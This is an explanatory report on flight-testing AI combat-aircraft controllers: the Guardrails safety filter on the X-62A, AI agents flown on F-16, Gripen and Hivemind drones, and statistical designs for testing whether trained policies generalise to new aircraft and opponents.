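### A safety filter between the policy and the aircraft

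An AI flight test can include a safety filter, a program that checks the AI's commands before they reach the aircraft. It lets them through while the aircraft is safe and alters them when the aircraft nears a limit. Engineers can analyse the filter separately from the neural network whose commands it checks. This matters for certification: Valpiani told reporters in 2024 that there was no route to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

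In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe flying a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. They completed 14 test points in five flights. On every flight, a human pilot gave the commands and tried to break the limits, so the flights tested the filter, not an AI policy.

Guardrails always has an escape ready: a level turn through 180 degrees. Many times a second, it simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way, H. It then mixes the pilot's command with the escape command:

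command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

λ = e^(−βH), and λ = 1 if H is zero or less

The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. When the aircraft is far from a limit, H is large, λ is close to 0, and the pilot has full control. At the edge of safety, λ reaches 1 and the escape turn takes over.

Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second towards forbidden airspace, and the escape manoeuvre requires a roll of 20 degrees a second away from it. When λ is 0.5, the aircraft receives a command to roll towards the airspace at 10 degrees a second. When λ is 0.8, it receives a command to roll away at 8 degrees a second. The pilot feels the aircraft's response change gradually.

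The filter kept the aircraft inside its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace in every test. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll across the boundary, with λ close to 1 throughout. A policy that issued random commands during those seconds would have followed almost the same path, so a reader could not tell from a perfect record of staying inside the boundary whether the policy's own commands respected it.

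Guardrails also depends on a very simple model. The model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind, and assumes that roll rate and load factor follow commands with the same kind of lag as in the earlier roll equation. With a limit of 4 g, the filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft overshot by a fraction of a g because its real response was more complicated than the model's. This small error is one of the few public measurements of how a full-size fighter departs from a controller's model. The model also left out changes in speed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. Their mathematical guarantee holds for the real jet only to the extent that the model matches it.

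A filter can also make a policy look worse. A policy trained without one has learned that a command to roll right makes the aircraft roll right, but near a limit the filter may roll the aircraft left instead. The flight dynamics then differ from those in training just when the aircraft has little room for mistakes. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. A policy that reacted quickly to each bounce could make the motion worse. Training with the filter in the simulator would avoid this mismatch, but the policy might then learn to rely on the filter and fly less safely without it.

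Opponents could also exploit the filter. Its guardrails began to act relatively far above the altitude floor, so the aircraft could maneuver less freely in the layer of air between. An opponent without a filter could move the fight into that layer, as "Banger" did against Falco.

Engineers can separate the policy's effect from the filter's by recording commands before and after the filter. The flight tests the policy as long as λ stays near zero. When λ is high, they can restart the simulator from that moment without the filter to estimate what the policy would have done, but the estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy. The X-62A flew with "enhanced safety rules" for autonomous aircraft in April 2026, during a project that ran alongside HAVE HEAT. Kohler doesn't report how often those rules overrode the AI.

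## The same methods on other combat aircraft

The X-62A can imitate the aircraft that a controller trained on, but most fighters cannot. Since 2025, AI controllers have also flown ordinary F-16s, the Swedish Gripen E and several uncrewed jets. These flights could show whether a controller that works in one aircraft also works in another, but only if we know what the engineers transferred between aircraft.

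When a company reports that its AI has flown a second aircraft, it is often hard to find out what was carried over from the first, because one product name can cover several possibilities. The company may have installed the same policy unchanged, retrained it, or trained a new one with the same method. It may also have kept only the surrounding software, which plans routes, passes messages between aircraft and returns control to a human.

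### Ordinary F-16s

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is one of a small group that engineers modified under the VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) programme by adding an autonomy kit, which connects an AI controller to the flight controls and mission systems. A pilot stays in the cockpit and flips a switch to change between human and AI control. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the flight came two years after the modifications began.

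The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a VENOM jet doesn't have the X-62A's model-following system, which makes VENOM a harder test than the X-62A in one respect. If the jet rolls more slowly than the simulated F-16, the policy has to handle the difference, or engineers have to retune its inner loop or retrain it. A policy that flies well on a VENOM jet can handle the response of an F-16 that an ordinary squadron might fly.

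A group of jets also allows experiments that a single X-62A doesn't. F-16s differ from one another because their engines wear at different rates and they carry different equipment under the wings. Engineers could fly one frozen controller in several of them and measure how much its performance varies. They could also have two AI-controlled jets fight each other. An error in the F-16's flight dynamics model would then affect both sides.

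James Valpiani, who managed the work at DARPA, said that the team had automated the F-16's sensors as well as its flight controls. Automated sensors could eventually let the controller fight without the data link that supplied the opponent's position in the X-62A's dogfights. DARPA doesn't say whether the controller has found and tracked an opponent with the jet's own radar.

It also does not say which agent flew, whether that agent had flown in the X-62A before, or what manoeuvres it made. Valpiani described the flights as an advance in "infrastructure", which fits the evidence so far. The flights show that engineers can connect an AI controller to a standard F-16 and let it fly. They would provide much more evidence about generalisation if DARPA took a controller from the X-62A, installed it unchanged in a VENOM jet and published both sets of results.

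### Models that state their own uncertainty

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which applies AI to BVR combat with several aircraft, now uses the VENOM jets. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI-controlled jets already fly mock dogfights routinely and that BVR combat is the next step. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports that the tests should grow from one aircraft to several over 12 to 24 months.

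Part of AIR deals with the simulator itself. The programme wants models that run fast, state their own uncertainty and improve with flight data.

Simulator speed matters because the controllers need so much practice. A million BVR fights of ten minutes each would take 19 years in real time, but a simulator that runs a thousand times faster finishes them in a week. A detailed model of a radar or a missile may be far too slow for that, so engineers often train a faster approximation to reproduce its output. The approximation has the detailed model's errors as well as its own.

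A model that estimates its uncertainty gives a range as well as a best guess. In a hypothetical example, it predicts that an F-16 with a certain load will take 20 seconds to turn, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. During training, the simulator can draw a different turning time from that range for each fight. This is domain randomisation, except that the width of the range comes from the model instead of an engineer's guess.

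Flight data then narrow the range. If engineers measure the turn n times, and each measurement has a standard deviation of s, the new standard deviation σ′ follows from the old one, σ, by

1/σ′² = 1/σ² + n/s²

With σ = 2 seconds, s = 1 second and four measurements, σ′ is about 0.49 seconds. The policy no longer has to allow for turns that take 17 or 23 seconds, so it can fly less cautiously. This would reduce the performance loss from unnecessary randomisation, which Chen and colleagues measured on the Crazyflie.

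Stated uncertainty would also help engineers choose which manoeuvres to test in flight next. If a policy in training starts to rely on a manoeuvre for which the model gives a very wide range, engineers can fly that manoeuvre before trusting the policy with it.

But the stated range can be wrong. The formula assumes that measurement errors are independent. If the same badly calibrated instrument timed all four turns, averaging them would narrow the range without removing the instrument's error. A model can also give narrow ranges for conditions where it has no data. Engineers can check the ranges against flights that weren't used to build the model. If ranges that should contain 90 out of 100 real turns contain only 60, they are too narrow, and a policy trained on the model will leave too little margin for error.

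VENOM flights can measure how an F-16 turns and how its radar performs, but BVR combat also depends on how far an enemy's missile flies, which the flights can't measure. That has to be estimated from intelligence, and the range of estimates may have to stay wide however many hours the jets fly. Valpiani said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of a real war.

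Controlling several aircraft also makes the learning problem bigger. If each aircraft has ten options at every decision, a pair has 100 combinations and a group of four has 10,000. The policy must also learn how to divide tasks among the aircraft. Training did not settle which of Toubman's two simulated fighters should fire.

### Two suppliers, one Gripen

In May and June 2025, the German defence company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on the Gripen E, a single-seat fighter built by the Swedish company Saab. Saab and Helsing report that Centaur steered the jet through beyond-visual-range manoeuvres on three flights and signalled to the pilot when to fire, and that the opponent on the third flight was a real Gripen D.

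A real opponent is a better test than a simulated one because it moves as a real aircraft does and its pilot can do something unexpected. The missiles had to be simulated because the opponent was a crewed jet, so, as with Have Remy, the flights couldn't reveal errors in the missile model. Three flights are also too few to estimate how often an agent would win.

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agents. According to the company's account in Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, the agents learned over millions of simulated flight hours, and one of them then controlled a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios. Saab says the flights "validated" this ability under real conditions, and that the Gripen's software design lets engineers add new AI programs without a special test aircraft.

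The account omits most of what an outsider would need to judge that, including the number of flights, the results, and whether the opponent was real. It also leaves unclear whether the agent tracked its opponent with the Gripen's sensors or received the position over a link, and whether the first version flew as it had left the simulator or Saab changed it after early flights.

The number of simulated hours doesn't show whether the agent will work in the air either. How much the training conditions varied would be a better guide. A million hours is 114 years, or six million ten-minute fights, which is more than any pilot could fly. But if every hour used the same missile model, the agent has practiced with only one missile.

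This transfer may still be easier than most. Saab describes the agents' job as tactical decision-making, which suggests that they give commands such as headings and speeds and leave the control surfaces to the Gripen's own flight controls. Saab also builds the aircraft, so it should have a very accurate model of how the Gripen flies. Peter Nilsson, who heads the unit that developed the agents, emphasised that the company owns "the entire technology stack". A firm putting its controller in another company's aircraft doesn't start with that advantage.

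### Hivemind on many aircraft

Shield AI, which supplied controllers for the X-62A's dogfights, sells a product called Hivemind that it describes as "platform-agnostic", meaning not tied to any one aircraft. Defense Daily's *Shield AI Touts Collaborative Flights Of Two AI Piloted Unmanned Jets* counts the MQM-178 Firejet, a small jet that normally serves as a target, as the sixth type of aircraft that Hivemind has flown. Two Firejets manoeuvred together over Oklahoma while two crewed jets shared the airspace. Defense Daily also reports that Hivemind was integrated into the Airbus DT25, another target drone, in less than three months, and that the drone then tracked an adversary aircraft on its own.

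The most informative case is the BQM-177A, a fast drone that the US Navy uses to imitate cruise missiles. Shield AI and the Navy first flew it in August 2025 to check its "Advanced Vehicle Control Laws" and some basic behaviours. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, describes these as required for autonomous control of the drone. Vehicle control laws act as an inner loop, so this was largely a test of that layer. Hivemind then flew two BQM-177As in a tactical exercise in December.

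Shield AI (2026) describes that exercise as "live-virtual-constructive", a military term meaning that it combined two real drones, an F-18 flown by a person in a simulator, and adversaries that existed only in software. The drones had to defend assigned patrol areas while the adversaries tried to get past them or attack friendly forces. Shield AI says the drones coordinated their defence but doesn't report how many adversaries got through.

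The Navy also called this a mission "beyond visual range". Veronica Wesson, who led the Navy's project team, explained that the drone flew further away than its remote-control operator could see. The phrase doesn't mean here that Hivemind fought with long-range missiles.

In February 2026 Hivemind flew a purpose-built combat drone, the YFQ-44A, for the first time. Anduril, another US defence company, makes the drone for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that the software completed every test point needed to show full integration, including mid-flight changes to the mission. Cranny-Evans's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* (2026) reports that the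 drone switched from Hivemind to Anduril's own software, Lattice, during the same flight.

A switch like that would allow a very clean comparison, because two controllers could fly the same aircraft on the same day from the same starting conditions, and the weather and engine condition would hardly differ. But the February flight was about integration, and Shield AI published no scores for either program.

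### A shared standard

The switch was possible because both programs and the drone follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a US government standard for connecting mission software to aircraft. The standard addresses the kind of mismatch found between BVR Gym and B-ACE. If every aircraft accepts the same kinds of message, engineers don't have to write a new translation for each aircraft.

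In June 2026 the Air Force gave Shield AI a production contract for the CCA programme. Shield AI (2026) said that by separating mission software from the aircraft, the Air Force could upgrade software on several types "without redesigning the airframe". This claim covers only the airframe, which can stay unchanged even if engineers rewrite the inner loop and retrain the policy.

A standard also can't make two aircraft perform alike. Suppose a tactical policy orders a half-turn away from an incoming missile, and both aircraft decode the command correctly. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft that can pull 5 g completes the turn in about 16 seconds, while one that can pull only 3 g takes about 28 seconds. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers nearly 11 kilometres in the extra 12 seconds. A policy that learned when to turn away in the first aircraft would therefore turn too late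 in the second, even with a perfect inner loop.

Engineers could avoid this by giving the policy the aircraft's turn rate as an input, or by having it calculate the time from a file of aircraft data, as NASA's dogfighting program did in the 1970s. Then they would only have to replace the file to switch aircraft. Hivemind may well do something similar, but Shield AI's announcements of these flights don't mention it.

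### What the engineers changed

Anduril's account gives some idea of how much work each new aircraft takes. In a statement carried by Joint Forces, the company said that integrating separately developed mission software was "a significant technical endeavour" and that A-GRA had made it quick. Anduril's team had worked on Hivemind for several months before the flight.

The other comes from Honeywell Aerospace, whose engineers used a version of Hivemind for outside developers. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the engineers began learning to use it in late April 2026 and flew a small multirotor autonomously by mid-June. The companies had estimated that this would take 54 weeks without Hivemind. Hivemind supplied route planning, mission management and communication between aircraft, and Honeywell then spent three months on its own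 program for detecting and tracking targets. In October a scout aircraft used that program to find a target and passed the information to a second aircraft, which flew there and delivered a payload.

| Aircraft | Controller | What carried over | New or adjusted for this aircraft | Was a trained policy frozen or retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 with VENOM kit | Unnamed AI agent | Not disclosed | Autonomy kit linking the AI to controls and mission systems | Not disclosed |
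| Gripen E | Saab's agents | Agents trained in simulation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| BQM-177A | Hivemind | Hivemind software | Vehicle control laws and basic behaviours, tested first | Not disclosed |
| YFQ-44A | Hivemind | Hivemind software, through A-GRA | Several months of integration work | Not disclosed |
| Honeywell's multirotor | Hivemind with Honeywell's additions | Route planning, mission management, communication | Honeywell's detection and tracking program | Not disclosed |

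The public evidence supports a modest version of Shield AI's claim, that shared software has flown on many aircraft and reusing it saves time. Honeywell's experience is useful evidence because its engineers did much of the work themselves. However, Honeywell is Shield AI's partner, and the 54 weeks were an estimate, since nobody did the job the slow way for comparison.

No published test supports the stronger reading, that one trained policy can fly any of these aircraft unchanged. The BQM-177A's control laws had to be in place before tactics could be added. This is consistent with the BVR Sim results, in which an unsuitable inner loop made a frozen policy fail in some aircraft. The long integrations are weaker evidence of retuning than they appear, because those months also included hardware installation, safety checks and contracting. Wesson said the whole Navy effort took 16 months and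 credited its speed to new contracting methods. That figure therefore can't be compared with Honeywell's six weeks to show whether Hivemind became easier to install.

The number of aircraft is also weak evidence of reliability, because companies announce successful flights and have little reason to disclose that a drone needed three sets of control laws before it flew properly.

The tasks also matter, because patrolling an area, following a route and tracking another aircraft all keep a drone well below its turning limits. Feedback can therefore correct most differences between airframes, and Hivemind's tactical software quite plausibly needs little change for such tasks. Those differences would be much more likely to matter in a close dogfight, where both aircraft fly at their limits, but none of these drone flights involved one.

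### Two drones over Nevada

On 26 October 2026, two of Anduril's FQ-44A drones flew in formation under Hivemind over the Nevada Test and Training Range and made coordinated air-combat manoeuvres, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that this was the first time collaborative combat aircraft had flown as a group and used beyond-visual-range tactics against aircraft. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, attributes the news to Shield AI, which sells Hivemind.

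Hivemind had already flown this type of drone in February, so the October flight changed the scenario, from one aircraft to two, but not the type of aircraft. Each drone had to time its movements to the other's, using information that may have arrived late. ALPHA's pincer in AFSIM depended on the same kind of timing. Two real drones that keep to a joint plan can handle real winds and radio links at least well enough to do so.

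Because an aircraft can follow its plan and still lose, the Air Force would need to fly the tactics against opponents trying to defeat them, and record how often the tactics win, to learn whether they carry over from simulation.

How much must carry over from the simulator also depends on how many decisions humans leave to the software. Comoglio reports that an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44A from the cockpit a few weeks before the Nevada flight. If a pilot picks the target and the moment to attack, the drone's software has fewer tactical decisions to get wrong, but it would have to make more of them alone if the drone lost contact with the pilot.

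In early December, two FQ-44As and two FQ-42As, the CCA that General Atomics makes, flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026) explain in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the event concentrates on networks and command. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the Air Force unit preparing the drones for service, said the lessons would include whether the radio works and whether the button for marking a target does what it should. The Air Force could also use the exercise to run the same tactical software on both airframes and see how much engineers had to change for each. Shield AI says its production contract allows Hivemind on other CCAs, so this comparison may soon be possible even if Emerald Flag doesn't include it.

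## What a convincing test of generalisation would require

If the Air Force runs the same tactical software on the FQ-44A and the FQ-42A, it should decide beforehand what counts as the same software, which fights to include and what to compare the scores with. Otherwise almost any result could pass as evidence that the software generalises.

### Why the test settings must be new

Reinforcement-learning researchers had a similar problem with video games. They commonly trained and scored a program on the same levels, so a high score could come from general skill or from memorising those levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) separated the two with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

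*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares nine policies trained to play the video game CoinRun. Eight were trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth on a new level every time. All nine were then frozen and scored on levels chosen separately from the training sets. Policies trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the test levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth policy, which had trained on about two million levels, did best. Scores on the test levels also showed that using a deeper network and adding random actions during training helped.

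These numbers are for game levels rather than aircraft types, so they don't apply directly to air combat. But PPO-All, the most broadly trained policy in the BVR Sim experiment, was trained on only five aircraft.

CoinRun's test levels came from the same generator as its training levels, which is a bit like moving a controller from one F-16 to another with a more worn engine. *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (2021) did the same, training on 400 levels and testing on 600. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) used a harder test, training on 500 levels and testing on more difficult ones outside that set. This is closer to giving a controller a missile with a longer range than any it trained with.

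According to Search, nobody has adapted CoinRun to the air domain. An air-combat version could generate aircraft instead of levels, drawing mass, drag, thrust, control delay and missile range at random and holding back some combinations for the test. It should also include models of real aircraft, because a policy might cope with every aircraft from one generator and still fail on a real type. Cobbe and colleagues cite a similar finding from other games, where success on human-designed levels depended strongly on the generator used in training.

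Developers can also make a test setting unreliable by trying too many versions of a controller on it. If twenty versions each have an even chance of winning any fight, and each flies 100 fights on a reserved aircraft, the best will probably win about 59 per cent by luck. After using those scores to pick a version, developers need another reserved aircraft to measure how good it is.

### Building the test

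An independent tester should first copy the whole controller, including its network weights, thresholds and input processing, and record a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The inner loop needs its own rule because tuning it made a large difference in BVR Sim. The tester could run every fight twice, once with the original inner loop and once with a new one tuned in ordinary flight without an opponent.

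Showing that a training method is reliable would require testing several controllers from separate training runs, not just one frozen controller, because runs can differ as widely as LEAD's did. Cobbe and colleagues repeated their main experiment five times, with new training levels each time.

The tester needs a simulator, an aircraft and an opponent that the developers have never seen. The tester should run all eight combinations of the old and new versions, because a controller might cope with a new aircraft or a new opponent alone but lose when both change.

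The tester can check the code that connects the controller to the new simulator by sending simple commands, such as a 90-degree turn, and by running a rule-based controller through the same connection. The tester should finish these checks before anyone sees a combat score.

The tester should draw a list of starting positions, speeds, altitudes and fuel loads at random in advance, and every controller should fly from that same list. Pilots can't reproduce a planned start exactly in real flight, so the tester can measure where the real fight began and start the simulated version from there.

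Two other controllers should fly the same fights as the one being tested. The first is a specialist trained for the new setting with the same method and amount of practice, a comparison the BVR Sim experiment lacked. The second is a simple rule-based controller, which helps show whether the setting is easy.

Some opponents should look for the controller's weaknesses. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemies probe a system repeatedly and testers adapt the attacks as they learn more about it. For a dogfighting controller, the tester could train a policy solely to beat it. Human pilots could study recordings and practise against it, which Banger had little time to do in the 5–0 match. Scores after no practice, ten fights and a hundred fights would show how soon opponents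 find a weakness. The guidebook warns that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats, so a controller that survives these attacks may still have weaknesses.

The tester should publish losses, draws, crashes and safety takeovers as well as wins. If a controller wins 60 of 100 fights, loses 20 and has 20 interrupted by the safety pilot, its win rate is 60 per cent, but 75 per cent if the tester leaves out the interrupted fights. Leaving them out would raise the score of a controller that flew so dangerously that the safety pilot had to stop it before it lost.

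### Performance kept

One useful measure is how much of the specialist's advantage the frozen controller keeps:

K = (F − B) / (S − B)

Here F is the frozen controller's win rate in the new setting, S is the specialist's and B is the rule-based controller's. K is 1 if the frozen controller wins as often as the specialist, and 0 if it wins only as often as the rule-based controller.

In BVR Sim's F/A-18, with a tuned inner loop, PPO-F16 won 22 per cent of its fights and Rule A won 11.4 per cent. K, which is PPO-F16's gain over Rule A divided by a specialist's gain over Rule A, would be 0.78 if the specialist could win 25 per cent, but only 0.18 if it could win 70 per cent.

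K becomes unreliable when the specialist barely beats the rules, because the formula then divides by a very small number. The tester should always publish the three win rates alongside K. K also applies only to the kind of fight tested. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

### Predicting real fights

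The other measure is how well simulation predicts flight. Before each real fight, the tester can simulate it many times with small variations and record the share of wins, p. The real outcome, o, is 1 if the controller won and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all the fights, and a lower score means better predictions.

A simulator that always predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning scores 0.25. If a simulator predicts 90 per cent every time and the controller wins 60 per cent of its real fights, the score is

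0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

An engineer would have done better to ignore that simulator and assume even odds.

A flight produces thousands of measurements, so the tester can compare more than wins and losses. Other useful results include the time to the first shot, the height lost in a turn and the distance by which a missile missed. The guidebook recommends comparing how much such results vary as well as their averages. This matters in combat because a simulator could predict the average turn correctly but miss the occasional very slow one that gets the aircraft shot down.

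A simulator also needs to rank controllers correctly if engineers use it to choose between them. Ferede and colleagues' simulator ranked first the racing network that did worst in real flight, so a test should fly several controllers, including some that did poorly in simulation. The probability of ranking them correctly by chance is 1 in 6 with three controllers, but only 1 in 120 with five.

### How many fights

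Even a perfect score in a short match leaves a lot of uncertainty about a controller's true win rate. A controller that wins 55 per cent of its fights has about a one-in-twenty chance of winning five independent fights in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A 5–0 score therefore gives a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound of only 55 per cent on the true win rate.

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft. If a controller passes in all five aircraft drawn at random from a large group, the lower bound on the share of the group in which it would pass is also 55 per cent. Thousands more fights in the same five aircraft wouldn't raise that bound.

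Comparing two controllers takes many more fights. The usual formula for the number each needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are their true win rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To tell a 50 per cent win rate from 60 per cent, each controller needs about 385 fights. For 50 and 70 per cent, 91 are enough, but for 50 and 55 per cent it takes about 1,560.

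Starting both controllers from the same positions can reduce these numbers, because the tester no longer has to allow for one controller drawing easier fights than the other. Suppose both controllers win from 40 per cent of positions, both lose from 30 per cent, only the better one wins from 20 per cent, and only the worse one wins from 10 per cent. Their win rates are still 60 and 50 per cent, but about 230 shared positions are enough to tell them apart.

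A test against human pilots needs more fights, because results against the same pilot tend to be similar. If ten pilots fly 40 fights each and the correlation between results for the same pilot is 0.1, the 400 fights provide about as much information as 82 independent ones. Forty pilots flying ten fights each would provide about as much as 210 independent fights.

Estimating K also requires many fights. If the specialist wins 70 per cent of its fights, the frozen controller 50 per cent and the rules 30 per cent, over 385 fights each, K is 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.15. With eight settings, there is also a one-in-three chance that at least one comparison will show a difference by luck, even if none exists, so the tester should name the main comparison before the first fight.

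Safety records need similar care. DARPA's 2023 dogfighting campaign had only 21 flights, so even if none had needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13 per cent.

### Why flights alone can't supply these numbers

To compare a frozen controller with a specialist at 385 fights each, the Air Force would have to fly 770 fights, which takes 77 flights at ten fights per flight. Repeating the comparison for every combination of three aircraft and three opponents would take 693 flights.

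The 412th Test Wing at Edwards flies just over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). This experiment would take up more than a third of them, not counting flights by the opposing aircraft. It would still cover few of the conditions a controller might meet. The Department of Defense's guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, threats and other factors could easily produce billions or trillions of combinations.

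A simulator can supply the large numbers if real flights check it. The guidebook recommends alternating between the two, with small, accurate tests repeating some of the simulated ones to see whether the results match. The tester can then correct the simulated win rate:

estimated real win rate = simulated win rate + average of (flown result − simulated result)

The average covers only the fights that the controller flew both ways, with a win counting as 1 and anything else as 0.

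Suppose a controller wins 70 per cent of 10,000 simulated fights. The tester picks 40 of them at random and repeats them in the air. The controller won 28 of these 40 in simulation and wins 24 in flight, and the results differ in only four fights. The correction is −4/40, or −10 percentage points, so the estimated real win rate is 60 per cent.

The 40 flights alone would give the same estimate with a margin of about 15 points either way. Using the simulator as well reduces the margin to about 9 points. The tester would need about 107 real fights to get that precision without the simulator.

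The saving depends on how often simulation and flight agree. If they disagree in more than about a quarter of the fights, this correction adds more uncertainty than it removes. Measurements such as the time to the first shot can help. If the difference between simulated and real times has a standard deviation of 6 seconds, about 32 fights are enough to detect an average error of 3 seconds.

The 40 fights must be a random sample, or the correction may be wrong for the other 9,960. The guidebook also recommends searching for conditions in which a small change alters the result sharply, and using them to choose real tests. Those flights are useful for finding faults, but the tester should keep them separate from the random sample.

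Flights with simulated missiles can't correct errors in the missile model. The tester would have to check that model against real firings or repeat the simulated fights with several plausible missile ranges.

The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulators that run the same software as the aircraft. It also warns that some decision-making software works properly only in real time, so running it faster may make the results less realistic. At normal speed, 10,000 five-minute fights would take about five weeks on one computer or a day on 35, which is slow for training but practical for a final test.

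### What the official guidance covers

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study requested by the US Air Force, reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal guidance on AI. An official from that office told the committee that its established test designs were insufficient for AI and asked, "How much testing is enough?" The committee recommended setting up red teams to look for weaknesses and testing systems against the threats those teams found.

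The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has since made the main lesson of CoinRun a rule. It requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, that developers never see, and that includes both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. It also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, which would help to distinguish a slightly different F-16 from a new type of aircraft.

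But the manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the method behind Falco, PHANG-MAN and many other controllers that have fought in simulators. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for such methods mature. Until then, the rule about hidden test data doesn't cover the controllers for which it perhaps matters most, since they can train on billions of simulated fights in one model.

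In 2025 the Department of Defense added guidebooks for earlier stages of testing, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The guidebook on autonomous systems covers machine learning and supports much of the test design above, including independent simulators, adversarial opponents and checks against real flights. Its practices are recommendations, so a programme manager can omit them more freely than requirements.

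### Secrecy and cost

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some results, since a published win rate for a real fighter could help an enemy. Officials have withheld the scores of the X-62A's dogfights, for example. Secrecy doesn't prevent a well-designed test, because testers with security clearance can still keep some aircraft and opponents hidden from the developers. The Air Force could publish K and the Brier scores for aircraft labelled A, B and C, though outsiders would have to trust that it had chosen the aircraft fairly.

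Developers could also run a public version of the test on open aircraft models. A frozen controller's score in JSBSim's approximate fighter models would reveal little about a real aircraft's performance. It might reveal something about the controller's tactics, but a company could avoid that by entering an older controller.

Cost is a stronger objection to flight tests. According to Search, DARPA's dogfighting programme took tens of millions of dollars, years of specialised work and hundreds of experts. The simulated part of the test is much cheaper. Testing three controllers in eight settings, with 385 fights per controller in each setting, would take 9,240 fights. Sun and Tan's experiment with two policies in five aircraft had about twice as many. Training the specialists would probably cost more than running the fights, since some of the AlphaDogfight policies took up to a month each to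 train.

Small drones can provide the first real flights, though a good result with them may not hold for a fighter. Larger uncrewed aircraft could come next. CNAS argues that test-safety rules should account for the different risk to human life when an aircraft has no crew. Under looser rules, two drones could fight at distances that are too dangerous for the X-62A and a crewed F-16.

### Is frozen transfer the wrong standard?

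One objection to a frozen test is that it penalises a controller for lacking an ability that no customer needs. Engineers routinely adjust flight controls for each new aircraft, and nobody considers an autopilot a failure for needing different settings in a different jet. The objection is largely right about the inner loop, which engineers can tune before combat.

A test can allow for this by limiting retuning instead of forbidding it. Cobbe and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, based on the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, that allowed unlimited training on one set of levels and then one million time steps of further training on the test levels. For a fighter, the test could cap the number of simulated fights, real flights and days of engineering work. The tester would measure K before any retuning and again after each stage of it. A controller whose K rises from 0.3 to 0.9 after two flights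 may be more useful than one that starts at 0.6 and never improves.

Retuning also creates a need for more testing, which the objection leaves out, because the new version is no longer the one that passed the test. The National Academies' committee recommends that an AI system with a critical mission, especially one that can kill, go through operational testing again before the armed forces field any substantial update. It expects most later tests to be shorter, and some could take place in simulation. Even so, a controller that needs retuning for every aircraft and weapon will need many such tests.

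The frozen score matters most for changes that engineers can't prepare for. An air force may not learn that an enemy missile flies further than expected until someone fires one, and by then there is no time to retrain the controller. It usually knows months ahead that it will put a controller in a new aircraft, so K after a fixed amount of retuning is the better guide for that change.
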